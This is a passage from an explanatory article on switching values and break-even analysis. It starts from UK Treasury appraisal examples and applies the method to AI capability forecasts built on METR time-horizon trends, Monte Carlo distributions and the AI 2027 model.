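# Switching values and break-even analysis in AI forecasting

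## What a switching value is

A switching value is the value of one input at which a model's conclusion changes, with all other inputs held fixed. Analysts calculate it to find out how wrong their estimate of that input would have to be to change the conclusion. The practice comes from the appraisal of public projects, where the input is usually a cost or a benefit and the conclusion is whether to spend the money. In artificial intelligence (AI) forecasting, someone whose extrapolation gives a date before 2028 can work out how much slower progress would have to be to move the date to 2028 or later. Someone who advises against launching a powerful AI system can work out how small the danger would have to be for launching to become the better option.

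Calculating a switching value is attractive in AI forecasting because many of the inputs are poorly known. Two people who disagree about the best estimate of a growth rate or a probability may still agree that it is well above the switching value.

An input is any quantity that goes into a model, such as a growth rate, a cost or a probability. Its baseline is its value in the model's central case. The conclusion rule is the exact test that turns the model's output into a conclusion, such as "the median date falls before 2028" or "benefits exceed costs". When the conclusion is a choice, the switching value is the break-even point, where two options are equally good. The margin is the distance from the baseline to the switching value, expressed as a ratio or a percentage.

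### A worked example: Option Willow

HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (June 2026) includes a small example with all of these parts. The document supplements the Green Book, the UK government's guidance on weighing the costs, benefits and risks of different ways to reach an objective. Option Willow is an imaginary five-year project to make a public service more effective. It requires an initial investment of £2,000,000, followed by yearly wage, equipment and environmental costs. After the analyst removes inflation and discounts later years (counting a future pound for less than a present one), the benefits total £3,540,000 and the costs other than the investment total £958,000. Benefits minus all costs, which the Treasury calls net present social value, come to £582,000, so Willow is worth doing.

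To find the switching value of the investment, HM Treasury sets the net value to zero and solves for the investment:

investment = benefits − other costs = £3,540,000 − £958,000 = £2,582,000

The baseline is £2,000,000, so Willow's margin for an overrun is £582,000 ÷ £2,000,000, or 29%. Whether that is enough depends on how far off such estimates usually are. For unusual civil engineering projects, the same guide gives an upper-bound correction for over-optimism of 66% of capital cost, which would take a project with Willow's figures well past its switching value.

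HM Treasury calculates a switching value only for the investment. The second and third rows below give switching values for other inputs, calculated from HM Treasury's figures.

| Input | Baseline | Switching value | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial investment | £2,000,000 | £2,582,000 | +29% |
| Total benefits, discounted | £3,540,000 | about £2,958,000 | −16% |
| Equipment costs in year 1, later years rising in step | £80,000 | about £204,000 | +155% |

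The cushion is £582,000 in every row, but the margins differ because that sum is a modest fraction of the benefits and more than the discounted equipment bill of about £375,000. Each margin assumes that the other inputs stay fixed. If benefits were 9% lower than estimated and the investment 14% higher, Willow would lose money, even though neither input would have reached its own switching value.

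The starting verdict can also be negative. The 2018 edition of HM Treasury's *The Green Book* has an example in which officials consider cleaning up 39 acres of contaminated land. The clean-up costs £10 million and brings £8 million of benefits, mostly from the rise in the land's value, so the project fails. It would break even if the cleaned land were worth about £251,000 an acre instead of the estimated £200,000. Here the switching value measures how wrong the officials would have to be for their refusal to be a mistake. The margin is about 26% when measured on the future price of the land, but about 30% when measured on the increase in price, which would have to go from £169,341 to about £221,000 an acre. Both percentages describe the same break-even point, so a margin means little unless the analyst states which quantity it refers to.

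### How it differs from a sensitivity test

Analysts more often run a sensitivity test, in which they change an input by a chosen amount and see how much the result changes. HM Treasury does this for Willow too. The net value falls from £582,000 to £507,000 in a "bad" scenario, where equipment costs are 20% higher than forecast, and to £432,000 in a "worst" scenario, where they are 40% higher.

This shows that each extra 20% costs about £75,000 and that the project is still worthwhile in both scenarios. It doesn't show how large an increase would change that conclusion. The table above puts that increase at about 155%, nearly four times as large as the one in the "worst" scenario.

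A sensitivity test can also show that the verdict changes without showing where. In the 2003 edition of HM Treasury's *The Green Book*, a computer system costs £1 million and saves £150,000 a year for ten years by replacing 15 staff at £10,000 each. Its net present value is £247,000. In the sensitivity test, the system replaces only 10 staff, and the net present value falls to minus £168,000. The verdict therefore changes somewhere between 10 and 15 staff, but the example doesn't show where. Dividing the £1 million by the discounted value of ten yearly payments of £1 gives a switching value of about £120,000 a year, or just over 12 staff. A manager who is confident of replacing 13 or 14 people can tell from this that the net present value would be positive, which the original test doesn't show.

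In a sensitivity test, the analyst picks a range for an input and calculates the resulting range of outputs. If the input range is too narrow, the conclusion will look more robust than it is. To find a switching value, the analyst starts from the conclusion and works back to the input value at which it would change. This calculation requires no judgment about which input values are plausible. The analyst has to make that judgment afterwards, because a switching value doesn't show how likely the input is to reach it.

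### A switching value needs a rival

A switching value depends on which other conclusion would replace the current one. HM Treasury's definitions differ on this. In 2018 it defined a switching value as the value an input would need for a proposal to "switch from a recommended option to another option", or to fail to get funding. *The Green Book (2022)* kept that wording. *The Green Book 2026*, published in February of that year, uses a shorter definition, the value at which an option "stops representing value for money". The June supplement repeats it.

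The newer definition still allows for comparison with a second option, though this is easier to overlook because the definition, read alone, seems not to need one. In the February edition, HM Treasury follows the definition with two questions that analysts might use switching values to answer. The first is what value would make the preferred option less attractive than another on the shortlist, and the second is what value would make the preferred option's net value negative.

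A switching value can depend heavily on which alternative the analyst chooses for comparison. Against an alternative with a net value of zero, the switching value for Willow's investment is £2,582,000. If there were a second option with a net value of £300,000, Willow's net value would have to exceed that, so the switching value would fall to £2,282,000 and the margin would shrink from 29% to 14%.

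The June supplement gives a fuller example, which compares five ways to reduce coastal pollution. The preferred option, Beech, expands an existing clean-up team and has a net value of £55 million. Extra costs of £55 million would reduce that value to zero, but extra costs of only £10 million would reduce it to £45 million, the net value of Dogwood, a ban on the pollutant. Cherry, an investment in new technology, has a higher net value of £60 million, but HM Treasury prefers Beech because Cherry is riskier.

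Some inputs affect more than one option. A rise in the clean-up team's wages raises only Beech's costs, but a higher value on clean water raises the benefits of all five options, especially those that remove the most pollution. An analyst looking for the value of clean water at which Dogwood overtakes Beech therefore has to recalculate both options.

Cherry's defeat also shows that "value for money" is not yet a conclusion rule. In the February edition, HM Treasury tells officials not to reject a proposal merely because its ratio of benefits to costs falls below a set figure. Even a proposal with a ratio below one may still be good value if it has large benefits that nobody can express in money. Yet the Willow example moves from "stops representing value for money" to "net value falls to zero" with only a "therefore". By the February standard, an official could defend Willow at an investment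 of £2,600,000 if it had some important unpriced benefit. Neither rule is wrong, but they give different switching values, and £2,582,000 is the one at which net value is zero.

Switching values are also useful for benefits that have not been priced. HM Treasury suggests calculating how much such a benefit would have to be worth for the proposal to come out ahead, then explaining whether past evidence makes that amount likely. The 2003 edition gives an example in which one option costs £1 million and another £3 million, so choosing the more expensive one implies that its unvalued benefits are worth at least £2 million. Because there is no baseline estimate of those benefits, the calculation gives a threshold to debate but no margin. US regulators use break-even analysis for much the same purpose.

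### Where the practice comes from

Development agencies were using these ideas well before anyone applied them to AI. In about 1977, UNIDO, the United Nations agency for industrial development, produced a manual on project profitability that treats break-even analysis, sensitivity analysis and probability analysis as three separate ways of dealing with uncertainty. The World Bank's *Economic Analysis of Projects*, a memorandum on how the Bank should assess projects, ends with a part on uncertainty, sensitivity and risk. A World Bank handbook has a section called "Switching Values" directly after the one on sensitivity analysis, in a chapter on risk.

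In the UK, HM Treasury's 2003 Green Book called the calculation "a crucial input" into the decision whether to proceed. It defined a switching value as the margin by which a benefit would have to fall, or a cost rise, before an option was no longer worth undertaking. From 2018 the definition refers to the value itself. People still use the term in both senses, so comparing two figures requires knowing which one each author means.

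Decision analysis, the study of choices under uncertainty, treats a probability as an input like any other. In its basic form, the analyst gives each possible outcome a probability and a value, then compares options by their weighted averages. In an example from the 2003 edition, a policy may bring benefits of £10 million, £20 million, £30 million or £40 million, with probabilities of 20%, 40%, 30% and 10%. The average benefit is £23 million against an expected cost of £15 million, for a net gain of £8 million. HM Treasury does not calculate a switching value for the probabilities, but if the chance of the worst outcome rises and the other three shrink in proportion, the policy breaks even when that chance reaches about 69%, up from 20%. In several of the AI cases, the disputed input is also a probability, that of a disaster.

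### Claims about the world and choices

Some conclusions in AI forecasting are claims about the world, such as when AI systems will be able to do a certain kind of work, or whether AI progress will become self-reinforcing. The rest are choices, such as whether to launch a system, delay it, or fund a programme that might make it safer.

The rival to a claim is its denial, so the calculation doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. For example, a forecast might be based on AI models' time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes in half of its attempts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the time horizon must double six more times to reach some target and that it doubles every four months. The target is then 24 months away. For the claim that it will be reached within 30 months to be false, the doubling time would have to lengthen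 to more than five months, a margin of 25%.

When a model informs a choice, its break-evens depend on value judgements as well as facts. Whether to delay a launch depends on how likely a disaster is, how bad it would be and how much people would lose by waiting. Appraisers have long treated such value judgements as inputs. The 2018 edition of HM Treasury's Green Book, for example, suggests calculating how much extra weight a pound for a poorer household would need before the preferred option changed. Two people can agree on every fact in a model and still have different break-evens, because they value the outcomes differently.

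Crossing the threshold also means different things in the two cases. Near break-even, a wrong choice loses little money, at least if the model is right. If Willow's investment had been £2,600,000, the loss would have been £18,000. A forecast date that slips from December 2027 to January 2028 reverses the claim "before 2028" but hardly changes the forecast, since someone simply chose that deadline. Crossing the threshold matters more for claims about self-sustaining progress, because on one side each advance leads to a larger one and on the other the process dies down.

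A claim and a choice based on the same model can have different switching values. A funder might support safety research because a forecast puts highly capable AI before 2028. If slower progress moves the date to 2029, the claim that it will arrive before 2028 is false, but the research may be just as worthwhile. The switching value for the funding choice, if it has one, is then an even slower rate of progress, which the analyst has to calculate separately.

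Many AI forecasts come from a Monte Carlo model, which repeats one calculation many times with inputs picked at random from stated distributions. Each run is called a draw. The model produces a spread of results instead of a single figure, so the conclusion rule has to refer to some feature of that spread, such as its median or the share of draws that fall before a deadline.

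## Finding the switching value of one input

When a model produces a single figure instead of a spread, the analyst finds a switching value by writing down the conclusion rule, setting the model's output equal to the rule's threshold, and solving for the input while holding every other input at baseline. For Option Willow, the threshold was a net value of zero, and one subtraction gave the answer. The same steps work for a forecast date, but the calculation usually involves a logarithm because many AI forecasters assume that capabilities double at regular intervals.

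### Time horizon and doubling time

A common way to forecast AI progress is to extrapolate the time horizon. The main source of data is METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page on which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes its measurements. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has each AI model attempt the same tasks several times and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the length of the task. The curve that METR (2026) uses is equivalent to

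chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the task's length in human time, h is the time horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. A time horizon is therefore a switching value, the task length beyond which a model is more likely to fail than succeed. For an 80% chance of success, the same steps give a shorter length, h × (1/4)^(1/β).

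A 12-hour time horizon doesn't mean a model can work alone for 12 hours, and METR finds that models are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, plotted the time horizons of leading models since 2019 against their release dates. The points lay close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling takes up the same height, so the doubling time was roughly constant. The paper estimates it at 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

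### From a doubling time to a date

Suppose that the time horizon starts at H0 and that the doubling time, D, stays constant. Then

time horizon = H0 × 2^(days / D)

The forecast date is the day on which this reaches a chosen target. Setting the right-hand side equal to the target and taking logarithms to base 2 gives

arrival time = D × log2(target / H0)

The logarithm counts the doublings between the starting horizon and the target, and D converts them into days.

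For example, take Claude Opus 4.6, which the AI company Anthropic released on 5 February 2026. METR estimates its time horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, so H0 is 12 hours. The target is 167 hours, or one working month. Kwa and colleagues chose this target partly because new employees start to be useful after about a month, so a model with a one-month horizon might be able to pick up the background knowledge that a job requires. For D, the example uses 131 days, METR's January 2026 estimate for models released since 2023. The target is 13.9 times the starting horizon, which is 3.80 doublings, so

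arrival time = 131 × 3.80 = 498 days

That falls on 18 June 2027.

Suppose the conclusion rule is "a 167-hour time horizon arrives before the end of 2027". The deadline is 694 days after the release of Opus 4.6. Growing from 12 hours to 167 takes 3.80 doublings, so the switching value of the doubling time D is 694 / 3.80, or 183 days. For the other two inputs, D stays at 131 days, which allows 694 / 131 = 5.30 doublings and multiplies the horizon by 39.3. The starting horizon could therefore be as low as 167 / 39.3 = 4.2 hours, or the target as high as 12 × 39.3 = 472 hours.

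| Input | Baseline | Switching value | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time (D) | 131 days | 183 days | +39% |
| Starting horizon (H0) | 12 hours | 4.2 hours | −65% |
| Target | 167 hours | 472 hours | +183% |

The formula uses only the ratio between the starting horizon and the target, so both have a margin of a factor of 2.8, even though the two margins look different. A 39% longer doubling time (D) is the same as 28% slower growth.

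Changing the conclusion rule can matter more than any of these margins. If the rule requires success on 80% of attempts, the forecast starts from the 80% time horizon, which was about 1 hour 10 minutes for Opus 4.6 in METR's March figures, well below 4.2 hours. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons double about as fast as 50% horizons, so the same D applies and the forecast moves to about September 2028.

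### When there is no formula to rearrange

Algebra gives an exact switching value, but it requires a formula that the analyst can rearrange. Some forecasting models are programs that simulate progress step by step and have no such formula. The analyst can still run the program with different values of the input and see which conclusion each one produces.

The simplest approach is trial and error. In the example, a doubling time of 150 days gives an arrival after 570 days, 175 days gives 665, and 200 days gives 760, so the switching value lies between 175 and 200 days. This method needs only a working model, and a rough answer may be enough. Someone who is sure that the doubling time is below 170 days doesn't need a more precise switching value.

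Bisection does the same thing systematically. The analyst starts with two input values that lead to opposite conclusions, tests the value halfway between them, and keeps the half of the range in which the conclusion changes. Starting from 100 and 200 days, the search goes as follows.

| Doubling time tested | Arrival | Before the deadline? | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 days | 570 days | Yes | 150 to 200 |
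| 175 days | 665 days | Yes | 175 to 200 |
| 187.5 days | 712 days | No | 175 to 187.5 |
| 181.3 days | 689 days | Yes | 181.3 to 187.5 |
| 184.4 days | 700 days | No | 181.3 to 184.4 |
| 182.8 days | 694.5 days | No | 181.3 to 182.8 |

Six bisection tests narrow a range of 100 days to less than two, and four more narrow it to about a tenth of a day. Bisection requires two starting values that lead to opposite conclusions. The model must also return the same output for the same inputs, which a model with random draws doesn't do unless the analyst takes extra steps.

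### Comparing the switching value with the evidence

In January, METR (2026) published new estimates of the doubling time after enlarging its set of tasks from 170 to 228. The table shows what each estimate implies for the example.

| Models included | Doubling time | Arrival | Before the end of 2027? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | January 2027 | Yes |
| Since 2023 | 131 days (interval 107 to 161) | June 2027 (March to October) | Yes |
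| Since 2019 | 196 days | February 2028 | No |

The conclusion holds across the whole interval for models since 2023, which lies below 183 days, but the estimate for the full series reverses it. In this model, a 167-hour horizon therefore arrives before 2028 if progress continues at its recent pace, but not if it returns to its long-run average. The shortest estimate would make the conclusion safer, but it covers a short period and few models. Kwa and colleagues had low confidence in their own trend for 2024 and 2025 because it included only seven leading models.

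The result also depends on the choice of tasks. With its older set, METR had estimated a doubling time since 2023 of 165 days, with an interval of 129 to 211. That interval includes 183 days, so an analyst using the older tasks couldn't have ruled out a reversal. METR considers the new set an improvement, but believes its slightly different mix of difficulty changed the trend. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the completion times for the rest.

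These January estimates all predate 3 March 2026, when METR fixed a statistical mistake that had made its fitted curves too shallow. The fix lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less. The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 includes the correction, but the 131-day doubling time doesn't. Lower values for recent models imply slower growth, so the corrected doubling time should be a little longer. The January data since 2023 cover about seven and a half doublings, and taking 20% off the last value alone would lengthen the doubling time to roughly 137 days, which is still far from 183.

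The example starts from Opus 4.6 because that model had the longest time horizon in METR's March analysis and its horizon is below 16 hours. On 8 May 2026, METR added a more capable model to its chart, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, none of which takes a person more than about 30 hours. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on coding agents and the software industry, also leaves out models with horizons above 16 hours when it extrapolates to the same 167-hour target.

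METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. A conclusion rule about "167-hour tasks" should therefore specify the kind of task. The January figures illustrate the method, but a current forecast should start from the newer measurements.

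The formula also assumes that the doubling time stays constant, but there is evidence that progress has sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed an 11-week investigation. It found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Benchmark scores also aren't time horizons, so dividing the 131-day doubling time by 1.9 would be a mistake. But faster growth would bring the arrival date forward, so it couldn't reverse a claim that the target arrives before a deadline.

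A slowdown could reverse the conclusion, depending on when it began, because the switching value of 183 days is an average over the whole period. If the time horizon first doubled twice at the baseline rate, reaching 48 hours in late October 2026, the remaining 1.80 doublings could take 240 days each and still meet the deadline.

### Errors in the level and errors in the growth rate

An error in the starting horizon affects the arrival time only through the logarithm. If the true starting horizon is half the estimate, the target is one doubling further away, which adds 131 days however distant the target is. The delay from an error in the doubling time grows with the number of doublings needed. If the true doubling time is twice the estimate, a 167-hour horizon arrives 498 days later, and a 2,000-hour horizon, a working year, arrives 967 days later.

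A small percentage error in the doubling time moves the forecast date further than the same percentage error in the starting horizon only if the target is more than about 2.7 times the starting horizon. A forecast of when models will go from a 12-hour horizon to a 24-hour one is therefore more sensitive to errors in the starting horizon.

The starting horizon is very uncertain, but for distant targets the logarithm reduces the effect of that uncertainty on the arrival date. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Even the low end is above the switching value of 4.2 hours and would put arrival in November 2027. Writing for METR (2026) in January, one of the main researchers behind the original time-horizon work warned that many people overstate the precision of these measurements.

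METR has also tried other reasonable ways of analysing the results for Opus 4.6. Excluding the publicly available tasks lowers the estimate from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Also adjusting for errors in the recorded task lengths lowers it to between 5 and 6 hours, depending on the type of curve. These estimates are still above 4.2 hours, but they remove most of the original margin.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, supports this conclusion. It examines how uncertainty about human completion times affects METR's results. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could change time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, less than the factor of 2.8 that would reverse the conclusion. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A 10% increase would raise D from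 131 to 144 days.

Kwa and colleagues explain why growth rates are more stable than levels. Tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in how hard they are for AI models, and an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's time horizon. If the error is the same percentage for every model, it moves the whole line on a logarithmic plot up or down without changing the slope, which represents the growth rate.

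If the error is larger for some models than for others, the slope does change. When METR switched to its new tasks, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for the much newer GPT-5 rose by 55%. The line became steeper, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. A doubling between 2 and 30 minutes may also represent a different amount of progress from a doubling elsewhere. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, found that the logarithm of human time tracks difficulty for AI well overall, but with a noticeable kink in that range.

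### The tenfold-error claim

Kwa and colleagues relied on the logarithm in their March 2025 paper. They wrote that even if their measurements were wrong by a factor of 10, the trend implied that within a decade AI agents would complete a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks.

A tenfold error equals log2(10) = 3.32 doublings. At their doubling time of 207 days, it would delay the result by 688 days, or less than two years out of ten. The claim would hold even with a much larger error. OpenAI's o3, one of the models they tested, had a time horizon of 110 minutes, which is 6.5 doublings short of 167 hours. Ten years allows 17.6 doublings. The extra 11.1 doublings correspond to an error of more than 2,000-fold.

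A tenfold error causes a shorter delay with METR's newer doubling times. The next table applies a tenfold error to the example by lowering the starting horizon from 12 hours to 1.2 hours.

| Doubling time | Delay caused by a tenfold error | Arrival with the error |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 296 days | October 2027 |
| 131 days | 435 days | August 2028 |
| 196 days | 651 days | December 2029 |

A tenfold error causes a delay of about 14 months if the doubling time is 131 days, compared with 23 months if it is 207 days. But the example's deadline is much less than a decade away, so an error of that size would reverse the conclusion "before the end of 2027" at the baseline doubling time. At 89 days, the conclusion would only just hold. The claim by Kwa and colleagues could withstand a tenfold error mainly because it allowed ten years.

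Kwa and colleagues attributed most of their uncertainty to future changes in the trend and to differences between test tasks and real work, rather than to measurement error. Naam raises both problems in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that METR's chart leads people to greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. If they overestimate it by a constant factor, correcting for this would delay the forecast by a fixed number of doublings. He also says that OpenAI's internal time horizon, at 80% success, grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. If that slower growth is typical of real work and continues, it matters more to the forecast, because every future doubling would take longer.

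### Missing, multiple and sudden switching values

Sometimes no plausible value of an input changes the conclusion. If the deadline in the example were the end of 2035, the starting horizon, H0, would have to be about three thousandths of a second for the target to arrive late. The shortest tasks in METR's set take about a second, so with the other inputs at baseline, no plausible measurement of H0 would change the conclusion. An input also can't change the conclusion on its own if its switching value is impossible, such as a probability of 130%.

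A claim can also lack a switching value because of the form of the model. The claim "a 167-hour time horizon will arrive eventually" has no switching value for D, because a time horizon that keeps doubling always reaches the target, however slowly. The claim would be false if progress levelled off below 167 hours, but the formula can't represent that possibility, so the missing switching value isn't evidence that the claim is true.

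Other models have several switching values for the same input. For example, an AI model's time horizon is the task length at which its success rate crosses 50%. METR's standard curve falls steadily and crosses that level once, but some of the flexible curves that METR tried in March don't have to fall steadily. Suppose an AI model succeeds at 60% of five-hour tasks, 40% of eight-hour tasks, 55% of ten-hour tasks and 30% of fifteen-hour tasks. Its success rate crosses 50% three times. Bisection between five and fifteen hours would find the crossing above ten hours and miss the other two. Bisection couldn't start from five and ten hours, since the success rate is above 50% at both. The remedy is to test values across the whole range before using bisection, and then report every range in which the conclusion holds. When METR added random errors to the task lengths, some flexible curves never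 reached 50%, so it gave no 50% time horizon for that method.

Finally, the output may jump over the threshold without equalling it. The arrival-time formula treats progress as continuous, but time horizons rise only when developers release new models. Suppose new models come out every 180 days after Opus 4.6. At the baseline doubling time, the trend reaches 167 hours on day 498, so the first model to meet the target comes out on day 540. If the doubling time is longer than 142 days, the trend reaches the target too late for that release, and the next one comes on day 720, after the deadline on day 694. No doubling time gives an arrival on exactly day 694, so the equation that sets the output equal to the threshold has no solution. Bisection still finds the switching value, because it only requires checking whether the conclusion holds at each doubling time tried.

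That switching value is 142 days instead of 183, which cuts the margin from 39% to 9%. Most of that drop comes from the gap between releases. Cotra notes that Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. With releases every 75 days, the last one before the deadline would be on day 675, and the switching value would be 178 days.

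## When the conclusion is a median or a probability

The extrapolation from Claude Opus 4.6 used a single doubling time, D, of 131 days. A forecaster who is unsure about D can give it a probability distribution instead, but then the wording of the conclusion rule matters more. "The median date falls before 2028" and "arrival before 2028 is at least 80% likely" have different switching values, though both sound like forecasts of arrival before 2028.

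Suppose D has a log-normal distribution, meaning that its natural logarithm, ln D, follows a bell curve. D is then always positive, and its errors are symmetric as ratios, so it is as likely to be more than twice its median as less than half of it. The median is 131 days, and the spread depends on σ, the standard deviation of ln D. The baseline is σ = 0.25, an invented figure that puts 80% of draws between about 95 and 180 days.

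### Fixing, shifting and widening

An analyst can change an input's distribution in several ways, and "switching value" means something different for each. Fixing the input replaces its distribution with one value, as if someone had measured it exactly. Shifting multiplies every draw by the same factor, which moves the median but doesn't change σ. Widening raises σ while keeping the median the same.

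| Change to D | "The median falls before 2028" fails at | "At least 80% likely before 2028" fails at |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing | D = 183 days | D = 183 days |
| Shifting, with σ at 0.25 | median D = 183 days | median D = 148 days |
| Widening, with the median at 131 days | no value | σ = 0.40 |

When D is fixed and nothing else varies, the chance of meeting the deadline is either 0% or 100%, so both rules switch at the 183 days found earlier. The rules switch at different medians when D has a distribution and the whole distribution is shifted. The median rule requires half of the draws to be below 183 days, while the 80% rule requires four fifths. With σ at 0.25, four fifths of draws fall below 1.23 times the median, so under the 80% rule the median can't exceed 183 / 1.23 = 148 days. This leaves a margin of 13%, compared with 39% under the median rule.

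Fixing D gives a different answer if another input is also uncertain. Suppose the starting horizon is log-normal, with a median of 12 hours and 95% of draws between 4.5 and 32 hours. The median rule still switches at a fixed D of 183 days. The 80% rule switches at about 158 days, because the conclusion must also hold for some of the low draws of the starting horizon.

Shifting a distribution by a constant factor also widens its spread in days. At a median D of 131 days, 80% of arrivals fall within a period of about 325 days, and at 183 days that period grows to about 450. Similarly, AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, expects new data to usually reduce the uncertainty in its forecasts, but data that point to later dates could increase it, because the later dates spread over more years. An analyst who shifts a distribution should therefore state whether its spread stays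 constant as a ratio or in days.

### How much spread the conclusion can withstand

The median date doesn't depend on σ in this example. For any σ, half of the draws of D are below 131 days, and a shorter doubling time always means an earlier arrival, so half of the arrivals come before day 498.

The 80% rule does depend on σ. The target arrives before the deadline whenever D is below 183 days, so

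chance of arrival before 2028 = Φ(ln(183 / 131) / σ) = Φ(0.334 / σ)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. That share reaches 80% at x = 0.842, so the rule holds as long as σ is at most 0.334 / 0.842, or about 0.40.

| σ | 80% of draws of D lie between | Chance of arrival before 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 115 and 149 days | over 99.9% |
| 0.25 | 95 and 180 days | 91% |
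| 0.40 | 78 and 219 days | 80% |
| 0.60 | 61 and 283 days | 71% |
| 1.00 | 36 and 472 days | 63% |

METR's interval for models released since 2023, 107 to 161 days, corresponds to a σ of about 0.10, which makes arrival before 2028 almost certain. But a forecaster who uses that interval is assuming that the period since 2023 is the right one to extrapolate. METR's estimates for the periods since 2024 and since 2019 were 89 and 196 days, each about 0.4 away from 131 on the logarithmic scale. Treating these two figures as one standard deviation either side of the median gives a σ of about 0.40, which is the switching value. Whether the 80% claim holds therefore depends on whether the forecaster includes the choice of period in the uncertainty.

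More spread can also make an event more likely. With σ at 0.25, the chance of reaching the target before March 2027 is about 16%. It rises to 25% when σ reaches 0.37, because the deadline is earlier than the median date and a wider distribution puts more draws before the deadline. Someone concerned about early arrival can't assume that a narrow distribution is the cautious choice.

In this simple model, the median does not depend on the spread. Many forecasts, however, add up several stages, each with its own distribution, and the median of a sum of log-normal delays is longer than the sum of their medians. For example, two independent stages, each with a median of 12 months and a σ of 1, have a combined median of about 29 months. Widening the distributions in such a model can therefore push the median past a deadline.

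### Finding the value by simulation

Most Monte Carlo models have no formula like the one above. The analyst has to estimate the chance of meeting a deadline by counting the draws that meet it, then adjust the input and run the model again. Bisection works here too, as long as each run uses the same random draws.

In the example, the analyst generates a list of random numbers z from a standard bell curve and turns each into a doubling time, D = median × e^(σz). To test a different median or σ, the analyst keeps the same list and recalculates D. Raising the median then lengthens every doubling time, so the share of draws that meet the deadline can only fall or stay the same. If the analyst generated a new list each time, a longer median could by chance give a larger share than a shorter one, and bisection could discard the half of the range that contains the switching value.

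Reusing the list makes the runs comparable, but the list may be slightly unrepresentative. The usual measure of this simulation error is the standard error, √(p(1 − p) / N), where p is the true chance and N is the number of draws. Near 50%, 10,000 draws give a standard error of half a percentage point, so a result of 50.4% isn't enough to conclude that a date is more likely than not. With 62,500 draws, the 0.4-point gap would equal two standard errors.

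To estimate the resulting error in the switching value, the analyst can divide this error by how fast the probability changes with the input. Near the 80% threshold, a probability estimated from 10,000 draws has a standard error of 0.4 percentage points, and each extra day on the median D lowers the probability by about 0.75 points. The estimated switching value of 148 days therefore has a standard error of about half a day. The analyst can check this by repeating the search with a few fresh lists of draws. If the probability barely responds to the input, the same simulation error produces a much larger error in the switching value.

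Ten thousand draws is a common choice. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, an earlier online tool, summarises 10,000 samples of its inputs. It also includes a second run with a more aggressive distribution for the computing power needed to automate all productive tasks, which is close to shifting, as this section uses the term. Extra draws reduce only simulation error, so they don't correct for an input distribution that is wrong.

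### An extreme test of the AI 2027 model

If an input seems to have no plausible switching value, the model may have a problem. The best-known case in AI forecasting involves *AI 2027*, a scenario that AI Futures Project published in April 2025, in which AI progress accelerates sharply during 2027. An accompanying model forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, much faster and more cheaply.

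The simpler of the model's two methods extrapolated METR's time horizons, measured at 80% success, from a starting value of 15 minutes. In some draws the horizon doubled at regular intervals, before accounting for AI speeding up research. In about 45% of draws it grew superexponentially, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before.

In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model. One objection was that the starting horizon hardly affected the superexponential curve. With the other inputs at their central values, the curve would reach a trillion-year time horizon before the end of 2029 even if it started at one nanosecond. A Reddit user had already rerun the simulation with a start of 15 nanoseconds, 60 billion times shorter than 15 minutes. The most common arrival date was still around mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

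The reason is a geometric series. If the first doubling takes t₁ and each later one takes d times as long as the one before, then

time for n doublings = t₁ × (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

When d is below 1, dⁿ shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the total never exceeds t₁ / (1 − d). The model's central values were t₁ = 4.5 months and d = 0.9, which give a limit of 45 months. Within that time the curve completes infinitely many doublings and passes every target, whatever the starting horizon.

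The next table applies the formula to a target of 250 hours, about a month and a half of work, and leaves out any speed-up from AI research assistants. That target is ten doublings above 15 minutes and nearly 46 above 15 nanoseconds.

| Curve | Time from 15 minutes | Time from 15 nanoseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential (d = 1) | 45 months | 206 months |
| Superexponential (d = 0.9) | 29 months | 45 months |

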